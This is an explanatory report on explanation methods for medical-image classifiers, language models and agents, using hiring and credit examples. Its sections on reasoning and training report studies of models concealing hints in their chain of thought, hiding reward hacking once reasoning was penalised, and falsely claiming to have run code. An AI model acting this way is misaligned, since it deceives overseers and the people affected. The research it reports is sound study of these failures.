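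IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5, so x's contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that the contributions always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two images. Shapley values also have this property, but they are far too slow to calculate exactly for thousands of pixels. Integrated gradients need only 20 to 300 runs of the model.

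The choice of baseline affects the result, as it does for credit scores. The formula multiplies by the difference between each pixel's value and its baseline value, so with a black baseline a completely black pixel always gets zero. This makes a black baseline a poor choice for diagnosing a collapsed lung, because the main sign is air where there should be lung, and air looks dark on an X-ray.

### Grad-CAM

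Grad-CAM is probably the most common method in medical imaging. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found that 47 of 127 studies used some explanation method, and 31 of those used Grad-CAM. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, applied it to DenseNet-121, a widely used image network, in four steps:

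1. Run the X-ray through the network up to its last convolutional layer. This layer divides the image into a grid of 10 by 10 cells and holds 1,024 values for each cell, one per "channel". Each channel responds to some visual pattern that the network has learned.
2. Calculate the gradient of the score for one finding, such as a collapsed lung, with respect to each channel, and average it over the grid. This average is the channel's weight.
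3. In each cell, multiply every channel's value by its weight and add up the results.
4. Set negative totals to zero and stretch the grid over the X-ray.

If one channel has a weight of 2 and a value of 3 in some cell, and another has a weight of −1 and a value of 4, together they contribute 6 − 4 = 2 to that cell. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the map can highlight a part of the lung but not a thin line.

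Chapagai and colleagues point out that in a network of this type, the map is the score broken down by position. Before step 4, the cells add up to the score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The only information the map adds is the position of the bright patch, so the patch doesn't confirm a high score, though a doctor who sees both might think it does.

### Concepts and prototypes

Kim and colleagues proposed TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a method that tests whether a named concept influences a model. An analyst who suspects that the model relies on chest drains collects X-rays with drains and a random set for comparison. In some of the original experiments, 30 pictures of a concept were enough. The analyst then trains a simple linear classifier on the network's internal values to tell the two sets apart. The direction from "no drain" to "drain" in those values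 is the *concept activation vector*.

Next, for each X-ray that shows a collapsed lung, the computer calculates whether a small step in the drain direction would raise the model's score. The TCAV score is the share of these X-rays for which it would. If the model's score would rise for 170 of 200 X-rays, the TCAV score is 0.85.

Any set of pictures produces a direction, even if that direction is meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and reject a concept whose scores don't differ reliably from 0.5. The score reflects only whether the concept raises the output, not by how much, so 0.85 could mean a strong influence or a slight but consistent one. The score is also a global explanation, so the hospital can use it to learn that the model has a problem with drains, but not whether a drain caused the flag on a particular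 X-ray. The analyst also has to think of drains before testing for them.

A *prototype network* builds the explanation into the model. ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues introduced in 2018, learns typical image patches from its training pictures. It compares parts of a new image with these patches and adds up the weighted similarities to reach a result. A radiologist could see that the software matched the edge of a patient's lung with the edge of another patient's collapsed lung. If it had matched two chest drains instead, she would probably notice. However, the network measures similarity with its own internal values, so it can rate two patches as similar for a reason she can't see.

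| Method | What it returns | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | For each pixel, the effect of a tiny change in brightness | Developers |
| Integrated gradients | For each pixel, a share of the difference from a baseline image | Developers who need contributions that add up |
| Grad-CAM | A coarse map of the areas that raised the score for one finding | Developers looking for shortcuts; clinicians, as a pointer to where to look |
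| TCAV | One number for each concept and class | Developers and auditors with a specific suspicion |
| Prototype network | Pairs of similar patches, with their weights | Clinicians who can judge whether the match makes sense |

### The weight-randomisation test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some explanation methods produce convincing heatmaps that outline the right object regardless of what the model has learned. They took trained networks, including one that classified photographs, and replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. A heatmap that depends on what the model learned should change as the weights are replaced.

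The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Those from Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant of gradient saliency, and from its combination with Grad-CAM stayed almost the same even when nothing remained of the trained model. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and needs no training.

In the integrated gradients map, the outline of a bird was still visible after many of the model's layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative contributions broke down almost at once. Anyone who judged the map only by its appearance could have mistaken the randomized model's map for a real explanation.

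In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so the networks could only memorise wrong answers. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

Later work has weakened the case for relying on this test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task and data, and that Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) showed that maps of random noise score well because they change completely every time. Passing the test is therefore not a good enough reason for a hospital to buy software, although a heatmap that never changes is still a good reason to question the product.

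### Heatmaps compared with radiologists' marks

The best-known medical comparison, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021–22), tested seven heatmap methods on ten findings in a public set of chest X-rays from Stanford. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group of radiologists did the same to show how well humans agree. The main comparison covered only X-rays on which the model had detected the finding, so wrong diagnoses didn't lower the heatmaps' scores.

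Grad-CAM did best of the seven, but its maps overlapped the reference outlines about a quarter less than the second group's did. It did worst on findings that were small, complex in shape or present in several places. For two findings, its maps overlapped the reference outlines more than the second group's did.

The most striking result was for support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes. The model detected them almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.969), yet the hottest point of the map fell on the device only 36% of the time. The model may have used something beside the device, or it may have relied on the device and the map misrepresented this. Saporta and colleagues acknowledged that their test can't distinguish between these explanations. If a model relied on a chest drain rather than the lung itself, a faithful heatmap would also miss the radiologist's outline of the lung.

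*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) addresses this directly with a more recent benchmark. The benchmark includes only cases in which editing the marked region of the X-ray changed the model's answer. In those cases, a heatmap that misses the region is wrong about both the anatomy and what influenced the model's answer.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested medical vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. They covered each of 256 squares of an X-ray in turn and recorded how much the answer changed. For most of the models they tested this way, the heatmaps tended slightly to highlight the squares that mattered less to the answer. The one exception gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the image had little influence for a heatmap to explain. Heatmaps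 for two ordinary X-ray classifiers matched radiologists' marks better than chance, but for one of them the hottest point was inside the mark in only 37.5% of cases.

Hospitals need to know whether a heatmap helps staff notice a wrong result. Chapagai and colleagues trained two models on X-rays from one US hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, with more than 300,000 decisions per model. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest rather than the background or the edges of the image. Wrong flags usually had heatmaps as plausible as those for correct flags. Adding the heatmap measure to the model's own confidence raised the AUC for error detection by at most 0.011.

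In Hanoi, 56.6% of one model's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half of the flags in which the model was most confident reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced it only to 50.3%. At the original hospital, choosing flags by heatmap slightly raised the error rate. The measure is crude because a map that highlights the wrong lung still counts as plausible. No radiologists took part, and a person might make better use of the same maps.

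In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 lung scans, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. The heatmaps also matched the radiologists' outlines unusually well. But the radiologists had already seen every scan once before they saw the heatmaps, so familiarity may explain some of the improvement.

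### What medical regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency agreed on non-binding good-practice principles for transparency in June 2024. FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* recommends telling users what a device is for, which patients it suits, how it fits into their work, how well it performs and where it fails, including known biases and groups of patients who were rare in the training data. The principles also cover the model's "logic", meaning how it reached an output, but only when this information is available and easy to understand.

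The FDA's more detailed guidance on AI-enabled devices has been a draft since January 2025. It includes a sample model card with the device's intended use, performance and limitations. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency made the final version a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The FDA also plans draft guidance on generative AI, the subject of a discussion paper it issued in August (FDA, 2026).

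US law comes closest to requiring reasons for each result in a rule that excludes some software from medical device regulation. Decision-support software can be excluded if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Covington's *What FDA guidance means for the future of health software* (2026) notes that another condition rules out software that analyses medical images. That software has to go through the FDA, which looks mainly at safety and performance.

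The EU's Medical Device Regulation likewise requires manufacturers to state a device's intended purpose, performance, remaining risks and limitations, but not the reasons for an individual result. The AI Act adds to these rules, according to joint guidance from the EU's device and AI experts in June 2025. Article 13 of the Act, which requires that deployers can interpret a system's output, will apply to many AI devices from August 2028, unless the Commission uses its power to limit it. A manufacturer could argue that a confidence figure and a guide to reading it are enough to meet this requirement.

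Patients have a weaker right to an explanation than borrowers who are refused a loan. Article 86 of the AI Act covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so it doesn't apply to software that is high-risk merely because it is a medical device. The GDPR's right to an explanation usually doesn't apply either, because a doctor normally makes the diagnosis.

### Performance or explanation

Some researchers think regulators are right not to require explanations. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods fail in ways that can mislead doctors about individual patients. They want rigorous testing instead, both where a model was developed and elsewhere, and caution against making explainability a condition for clinical use. Medicine has long worked this way with drugs, and doctors prescribed aspirin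 for some 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain.

A bad explanation can also be worse than none. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Boris Babic and colleagues say after-the-fact explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding", because doctors believe they understand the model better when they don't. *To explain or not to explain?* adds that clinicians may mistake a correlation the model found for a cause.

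The reply is that testing gives only an average, while a doctor has to decide about one patient. If 94% of a system's flags are correct, the doctor still needs a way to recognise the other 6%. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* argues that physicians should be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to a system's conclusion so that they can evaluate it. They may also be liable if they follow a wrong conclusion. The three regulators accept part of this argument, since their principles recommend disclosing a system's logic to help users assess its output critically.

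The reply shows why a doctor needs grounds to overrule the software, but it doesn't show that a heatmap provides them. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, confidence was a better warning than the heatmap, though still a modest one. Testing at the new hospital would have revealed much more. With the original settings, one model's detection rate for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% at the first hospital to under 1% at Stanford. The model still ranked the patients reasonably well, so resetting the threshold on local X-rays could have recovered many of the missed cases. The three regulators' principles already suggest giving hospitals instructions for local testing. Making that binding would probably protect patients better than requiring a heatmap.

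Radiologists also have an advantage over credit officers, because they can look at an X-ray and judge for themselves whether a lung has collapsed. A heatmap that points them to the right area can therefore be useful even if it explains the model badly. Heatmaps don't help in this way when a model detects something no doctor can see, such as anaemia in a photograph of the retina. A doctor who doubts such a result can't check it by looking at the heatmap or the photograph, but she can order a blood test.

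## Explanation methods for language models and agents

A recruiter who wants to know why a language model gave an applicant a low score can ask the model. Within seconds it produces a polite, specific explanation that looks ready to use in a rejection letter. This is more convenient than producing a heatmap or calculating Shapley values, but the way a language model generates text does not guarantee that its explanation describes what lowered the score.

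Suppose the logistics company now uses a version of RankFit built on a language model. The model reads each application for the warehouse job, along with any comments from recruiters, and scores it from 0 to 100. One applicant scores 41, below the cut-off of 50, and asks why. The company could base its answer on the reasons the model gives when prompted, the reasoning the model wrote before the score, the model's citations to her documents, or an analysis of the model's internal computation.

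### Reasons given on request

A language model generates text one token at a time, calculating how likely each possible next token is given the text so far, then picking one. When the recruiter asks for reasons, the text so far contains the application, the score and the question, but no record of the calculation that led to 41. The model then generates reasons that would suit a low score. If the recruiter replaced the 41 with 78, the model would probably justify that score just as fluently.

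Models have some access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 identified the concept about 20% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a recruiter can't tell from the text whether a particular answer is accurate.

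The recruiter can still use the answer as a list of things to check. If the model writes that the applicant has little experience with large teams and her CV mentions a team of 30, the recruiter has found a mistake. But the company shouldn't present the answer to her as the reason for the rejection, because its only evidence for that reason is text the model wrote afterwards.

### Reasoning written before the answer

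Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Users of older models got a similar effect by adding "think step by step" to a question. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* explains that developers now train models to reason this way through reinforcement learning, which favours whatever reasoning helps earn a high reward.

Reasoning that a model writes before giving a score is better evidence of how it reached the score than a reason given afterwards. The model generates the score from text that includes the reasoning, so the reasoning can affect the score. But the reasoning can also leave out something that mattered more.

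Researchers measure how often this happens by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, write the test as

F = 1 if the reasoning mentions the hint, and 0 if it doesn't

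They count only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. If a hint changes 300 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 90 of those cases, the average of F is 30%.

A recruiter's comment could have the same effect as the professor's opinion. If the applicant's file includes the comment "I doubt she'd stay", it may lower her score while the reasoning covers only her qualifications.

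Miles Turpin, Julian Michael, Ethan Perez and Samuel Bowman introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the answer choices for the sample questions in the prompt so that the correct one was always (A). OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 then tended to choose (A) for the new question and gave other reasons for the choice. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

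Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether reasoning models disclose what influences their answers (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length and apparent care are not evidence that the reasoning is complete.

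More recent results vary widely between models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same kinds of hint on 12 models with downloadable weights, in 41,832 runs. When a hint changed a model's answer, the rate at which the reasoning mentioned it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. This rate depended more on the training method and model family than on size. Across all the models, when the hint was a suggestion from another person, the rate was 53.9%. The exact figures are uncertain because they depend on what counts as a mention. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

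The applicant would normally see only the model's final text, which discloses much less than its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open models. The final answer mentioned the hint in about a third of them. In 55.4%, only the reasoning mentioned it, and in 11.8%, neither the reasoning nor the answer did. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using one.

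Reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) compared models' answers to reversed questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave plausible arguments each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first. The test catches only contradictions, so it would miss unfaithful reasoning in a model that always marks down career breaks.

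Asking a model to check its own reasoning helps only partly. In the same research, Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked for clearly illogical steps in its own earlier answers to 69 questions. It found all 13 errors that people had confirmed but also raised 40 false alarms.

### Incomplete or unfaithful reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava object that leaving out a hint can make reasoning incomplete without making it false. The hint test labelled at least 80% of the reasoning from three small models unfaithful. They then ran two other tests on the same texts, both of which check whether the model's answer changes. One replaces the reasoning with three dots, and the other makes the model unlearn individual reasoning steps. For one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts that the unlearning test could evaluate contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer.

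They also generated many explanations for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, at least one of 16 explanations from Google's small model Gemma 3 mentioned it for close to 90% of questions. For the other two models, the rate stayed below 50%. Generating more explanations hardly increased mentions of hints in the metadata or the formatting.

A rejected applicant, however, gets only one letter. If each attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 attempts would mention it 89% of the time, but a single letter would omit it 87% of the time. The company can fairly treat written reasoning as a partial account, but the missing part may be the one that matters legally, such as a reason the company wasn't allowed to use. US credit law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, so a letter that omits one can break the law even if every reason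 in it is true.

### How training can hide reasons

According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning teaches a reasoning model that it can write anything in its chain of thought without punishment. The model then has little to gain from leaving a shortcut out of its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes an accident that showed what can happen when the chain of thought loses this protection from punishment.

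*Reward hacking* means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task, for example by writing a program that passes its tests but doesn't work. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for such shortcuts also reached the written reasoning. Hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If 100 hacks had become 126, the number of unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46.

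In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

Explanation duties could create similar pressure. A company worried about discrimination claims might train its hiring model not to mention career breaks or maternity leave in its reasoning. The reasoning would then look lawful, but the model could still mark applicants down for either.

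Developers can also train models to acknowledge when a cue has influenced them. Siegel and Turpin, writing for the company Scale AI, describe one such method. In their experiments, all the models still learned to exploit shortcuts, but only those trained this way acknowledged doing so. A buyer of hiring software could reasonably ask whether the provider has trained its model this way and whether it has ever penalised the model's reasoning.

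### Citations to documents

RankFit can attach a citation to a statement, as in "manages a team of eight (CV, page 2)". Systems usually do this through *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which search software selects passages from a set of documents and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer that cites them. Some products generate the answer first and look for matching passages afterwards, so those passages can't have influenced it.

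The applicant can check a citation herself. If page 2 of her CV lists 18, she can point out that the model got the number wrong.

Many citations in AI-generated text do not support the sentences they are attached to. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang tested four AI search engines in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) and found that only 74.5% of citations did. Current systems are probably better, but a company that puts AI-generated citations in rejection letters should still check them.

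A citation can also be correct even though the model didn't use the cited source to produce the statement. The model may write something it learned in training and then add a reference that happens to match. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), Jonas Wallat, Maria Heuss, Maarten de Rijke and Avishek Anand found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this way. This is less likely when the cited source is a private person's CV, which the model has probably never seen.

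The greater risk in hiring is that the model relies on a document for a bad reason. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that four models relied on sources whose methods sounded rigorous, and that impossible statistics in a source barely changed how much they relied on it. Written reasoning didn't correct this. An applicant who claims to have "cut picking errors by 140%" might therefore get credit for an impossible result, even if the model cites the claim accurately.

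A citation can support a statement in the letter about which facts the model referred to, but it doesn't show how much those facts counted. The team of eight may have lowered the applicant's score by 30 points or not at all.

### Tracing the computation inside the model

Researchers can also study the internal values from which a model calculates its output. The most detailed method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the main steps behind one output:

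1. Train a replacement for part of the model. Its internal units, called features, are easier to interpret, and each tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as numbers ending in 6.
2. Run the prompt and record which features become active.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the output.
4. Remove the weak connections, then group and label the remaining features by hand.
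5. Change some of these features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues used the method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the sum. Another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught at school (add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens) rather than the one it had used.

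The researchers got a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A person needed several hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a CV with a job advertisement is much longer. Spending three hours on each of 360 rejected applicants would take 1,080 hours, and at that success rate only about 90 of them would get a useful answer. The employer also needs access to the model's internal values, which it doesn't have if it rents a closed model over the internet.

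A *probe*, which takes much less computation, is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal values, like the one that finds the "chest drain" direction in an X-ray model. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to predict whether a model would use a hint. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning did as well as a second language model that read the complete reasoning. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than the second model. Much of the information about the hint's influence was therefore present inside the model before it wrote any reasoning.

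*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents VERITAS, a method meant to make such information readable. For every token of the reasoning, it translates the values in the model's successive layers into words. A classifier trained on these traces detects unfaithful reasoning and helps locate where the unfaithfulness begins. The method worked on different datasets and types of model. RankFit's provider could use it to identify which explanations to distrust, but knowing that the reasoning is unfaithful doesn't give the applicant the real reason.

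In hiring, these methods are currently more useful for audits than for explaining decisions to individual applicants. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had several models screen job candidates. When the prompts included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this. In models whose internal values they could access, the researchers neutralised the directions associated with race and gender, which kept the differences below 2.5%. A provider could report such a result in its technical file, but it wouldn't explain an individual applicant's score.

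### Records of what an agent did

Suppose RankFit works as an agent that opens files, looks up certificates and sends rejections. If it misspells a name when searching a register, even a perfect account of how the model weighed the evidence may not reveal the mistake. The mistake would show up in a record of the agent's actions, the tools it used, the data it received and the approvals people gave. The duty to disclose whom an agent acts for doesn't cover this information.

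The software around the model should record an agent's actions, because the agent's own report is only another explanation generated on request and can be false. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the research group Transluce found that the OpenAI model repeatedly described running code when it had no tool for doing so, and defended these descriptions when users questioned them.

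For the rejected applicant, a simplified log might look like this:

| Time | Event | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Data read | CV, application form, recruiter's comment |
| 09:14:06 | Tool used | Search for "Kowalski" in the register of forklift certificates: no result |
| 09:14:15 | Model output | Score of 41, with written reasoning |
| 09:14:16 | Rule applied | Reject, because the score is below 50 |
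| 17:30:40 | Approval | Recruiter approved 360 rejections together and opened none of the applications |

The applicant's name is Kowalska, and she has a certificate.

Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from a German engineering association, lists three purposes for these logs: detecting risks, letting the provider monitor the system after its release, and helping the deployer oversee its use. The list does not include answering questions from affected people. The Act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, so RankFit's provider has considerable freedom in deciding what to log. Companies generally have to keep the logs for at least six months, so if an applicant asks later than that, the log of her application may no longer exist.

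The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 adds detail. According to the draft text, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a log entry can contain:

- the time of the event
- the component, system or person that generated the entry
- a code for the type of event
- the data itself, such as inputs or outputs
- a severity level

The draft's list of triggers for a log entry includes users' requests and their outcomes, software errors, signs of bias and human interventions. Its headings don't include tool use, but the draft counts communication between a system and its components, and the use of external data, as possible sources of information to log. That would cover the search for the certificate. The draft also requires logging to make related events traceable to each other if this is necessary to manage risk and technically feasible. Without such links, the company might have records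 of a failed search and a low score but be unable to tell that both concern the same applicant.

Under the draft, providers choose what to log according to risk and must justify their criteria in the technical documentation. A provider concerned mainly with breakdowns could log every crash in detail but little about rejections. VDE's summary of the required contents adds to this concern because it lists mostly error codes, retries and recovery steps. A search that runs normally and finds nothing is not an error in that sense, even if the name is wrong.

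The draft has access rules for providers, organisations that use AI and third parties. Its list of contents has no heading for affected persons, though the draft mentions "user redress" as a possible purpose of logging. The applicant would have to rely on other law, such as the GDPR's right of access to her own data.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage. DIN's project page for the standard, *Artificial intelligence*, refers to a 2026 edition but still lists the German version as a project. Only the separate European standard on logging, which is still unfinished, is meant to create a presumption of compliance with Article 12.

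### Answering the rejected applicant

The company can now compare what each source would let it tell Ms Kowalska.

| Source | What the company could honestly write |
|---|---|
| Reasons given on request | "When we asked the software to explain your score, it wrote that you had little experience with large teams. We can't confirm that this affected the score." |
| Written reasoning | "Before scoring your application, the software wrote that you might not stay long, and referred to a recruiter's comment. Other factors that it didn't mention may also have counted." |
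| Citations | "The software cited page 2 of your CV, which says that you manage a team of eight. We advertised for someone who has managed at least 20 people." |
| Internal analysis | "We have no analysis of the model's internal computation for your application." |
| Log | "The software searched for your forklift certificate under the wrong name and found nothing. It then scored your application 41, and our cut-off is 50. A recruiter approved the rejection without opening your application." |

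The sentence based on reasons given on request is honest but useless, and the company should leave it out. The log is the most helpful source because it shows a specific mistake she can contest. It also shows the system's role in the decision, which Article 86 of the AI Act requires a deployer to explain. The written reasoning reveals a comment she would otherwise never have heard about. If the GDPR's right to an explanation applies, the company must disclose that comment, even if it is tempted not to, because it must show which of her data it used. That right likely applies when nobody opened her application.

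She can't tell from these sentences whether she was denied the interview because of the certificate, the comment or the size of her team. To find out, the company can correct the name and rerun the application several times, since a language model's scores can vary between runs. If the new scores are around 60, the failed search was enough to cause the rejection. If they stay near 41, the company can also remove the comment and repeat the test. If the scores still don't change and the team size makes no difference either, the company doesn't know why its software rejected her. It should tell her so and have a recruiter read her application.

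## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

The logistics company can find out whether a recruiter's comment lowered Ms Kowalska's score by deleting the comment and running the software again. Analysts test explanations of scoring models in much the same way. They work out what else would be true if the explanation were faithful, and check that, because a complicated model has no list of its real reasons to compare the explanation with.

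### Removing the inputs named as reasons

If debt was the main reason for refusing the borrower, lowering her debt should improve her result considerably. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* gives the formula for a common version of this test, called *comprehensiveness*:

C = s(x) − s(x without R)

R is the set of inputs that the explanation names, and s measures how strongly the model supports its decision about applicant x. For a refusal, s can be the number of points by which the applicant falls short of the cut-off. The analyst removes an input by replacing its value with a reference applicant's. A large C suggests that the refusal depended on the named inputs.

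In a companion test, *sufficiency*, the analyst keeps the named inputs and replaces all the others. If the named inputs were enough to cause the refusal, the score should stay low.

The table shows both tests applied to the earlier credit model, in which the borrower scores 575 and needs 620. The reference applicant earns €40,000, owes €5,000 and has lived at her address for 36 months.

| Named reason | Score after replacing only this input | C | Score after replacing everything else |
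|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 645 | 70 | 635 |
| Address | 615 | 40 | 665 |
| Income | 595 | 20 | 645 |

Debt does best on both tests. Address does better than income on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency, because a recent move lowers the score only if the applicant also has high debts. So an auditor comparing a letter that cites address with one that cites income would get opposite results from the two tests.

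*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that these two measures and a third, which checks whether the contributions predict changes in the score, can all contradict one another. It traces the contradictions to ambiguity in the explanations. An explanation that cites "debt" can mean that the refusal depended on her debt or that her debt was enough to cause it, and each claim needs a different test. The analyst therefore has to decide what the explanation is for before choosing a test.

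In one of its examples, a short credit history and heavy card use together add 4 to an applicant's risk (in log-odds), while missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, 2 each, so a letter with two reasons would name missed payments and enquiries. If the card-use figure was a clerical error, correcting it would remove all 4, but the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

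Removal tests can also mislead when the replacement values create an applicant unlike anyone in the training data, because the model may behave oddly for such an applicant. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) adds that some metrics work so much like the explanation method that they mainly measure how similar the two are. For example, if a lender uses the same reference applicant for its Shapley values and for its test, the test won't reveal whether that applicant is a poor choice.

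### Comparing with a known model

An analyst can also build a model whose workings she knows, such as the short credit formula, and check whether the explanation method recovers them. She can then judge the explanation right or wrong, provided she has defined what a correct one would be.

The test can't establish that the method also works on the lender's real model, and it can be easy to pass. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) point out in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that most attribution methods explain a linear formula correctly. A lender whose model has several thousand decision trees learns little from such a result, and should at least test the method on a known model with thresholds and interactions.

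### Checking stability

The third test is to change something that should hardly matter and see whether the explanation stays roughly the same. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, recorded age in bands instead of as an exact number. Few predictions changed (0.8–5.8%), but for 45–94% of people, depending on the set-up, the contribution SHAP assigned to age changed considerably while the predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of inputs hardly changed, and the top three typically stayed the same, so a letter that lists reasons in order would be safer than one that gives the SHAP values. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between repeated runs.

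*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a reliability measure based on several stability axioms. Exact Shapley values generally violate the axiom on redundant inputs, and they satisfy three others only under restrictive assumptions, such as that the model is smooth.

A stable explanation can still be wrong. A lender that blamed every refusal on debt would get a perfect stability score, whatever the real reasons. This is why the weight-randomisation test for heatmaps checks for explanations that stay the same even when the model's weights are randomised. A faithful explanation should also change abruptly when the model's output does, as the credit formula's does when debts pass €10,000.

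### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists in the United States who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal disagree on whether bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

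One study compared six explanation methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on four datasets. Its simplest measure of agreement is the share of top-ranked inputs that two methods have in common. If two lists of five share three inputs, agreement is 60%.

On the COMPAS data about reoffending, the lists of the top five inputs overlapped fairly well, but COMPAS has only seven inputs, so any two lists of five must share at least three. The order was less consistent. For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave some people rankings that tended to run in opposite directions. Disagreement was stronger on German loan data, which has 20 inputs, and strongest on news articles, where each word is an input. On the articles, most pairs of methods gave the same word the same rank in less than 10% of the top 11 places.

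*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a more recent comparison on a credit model, found closer agreement about which inputs matter. Eight inputs were in both SHAP's and LIME's overall top ten. But LIME ranked owning a home first, while SHAP ranked it only eleventh.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. Participants gave three main reasons for preferring one:

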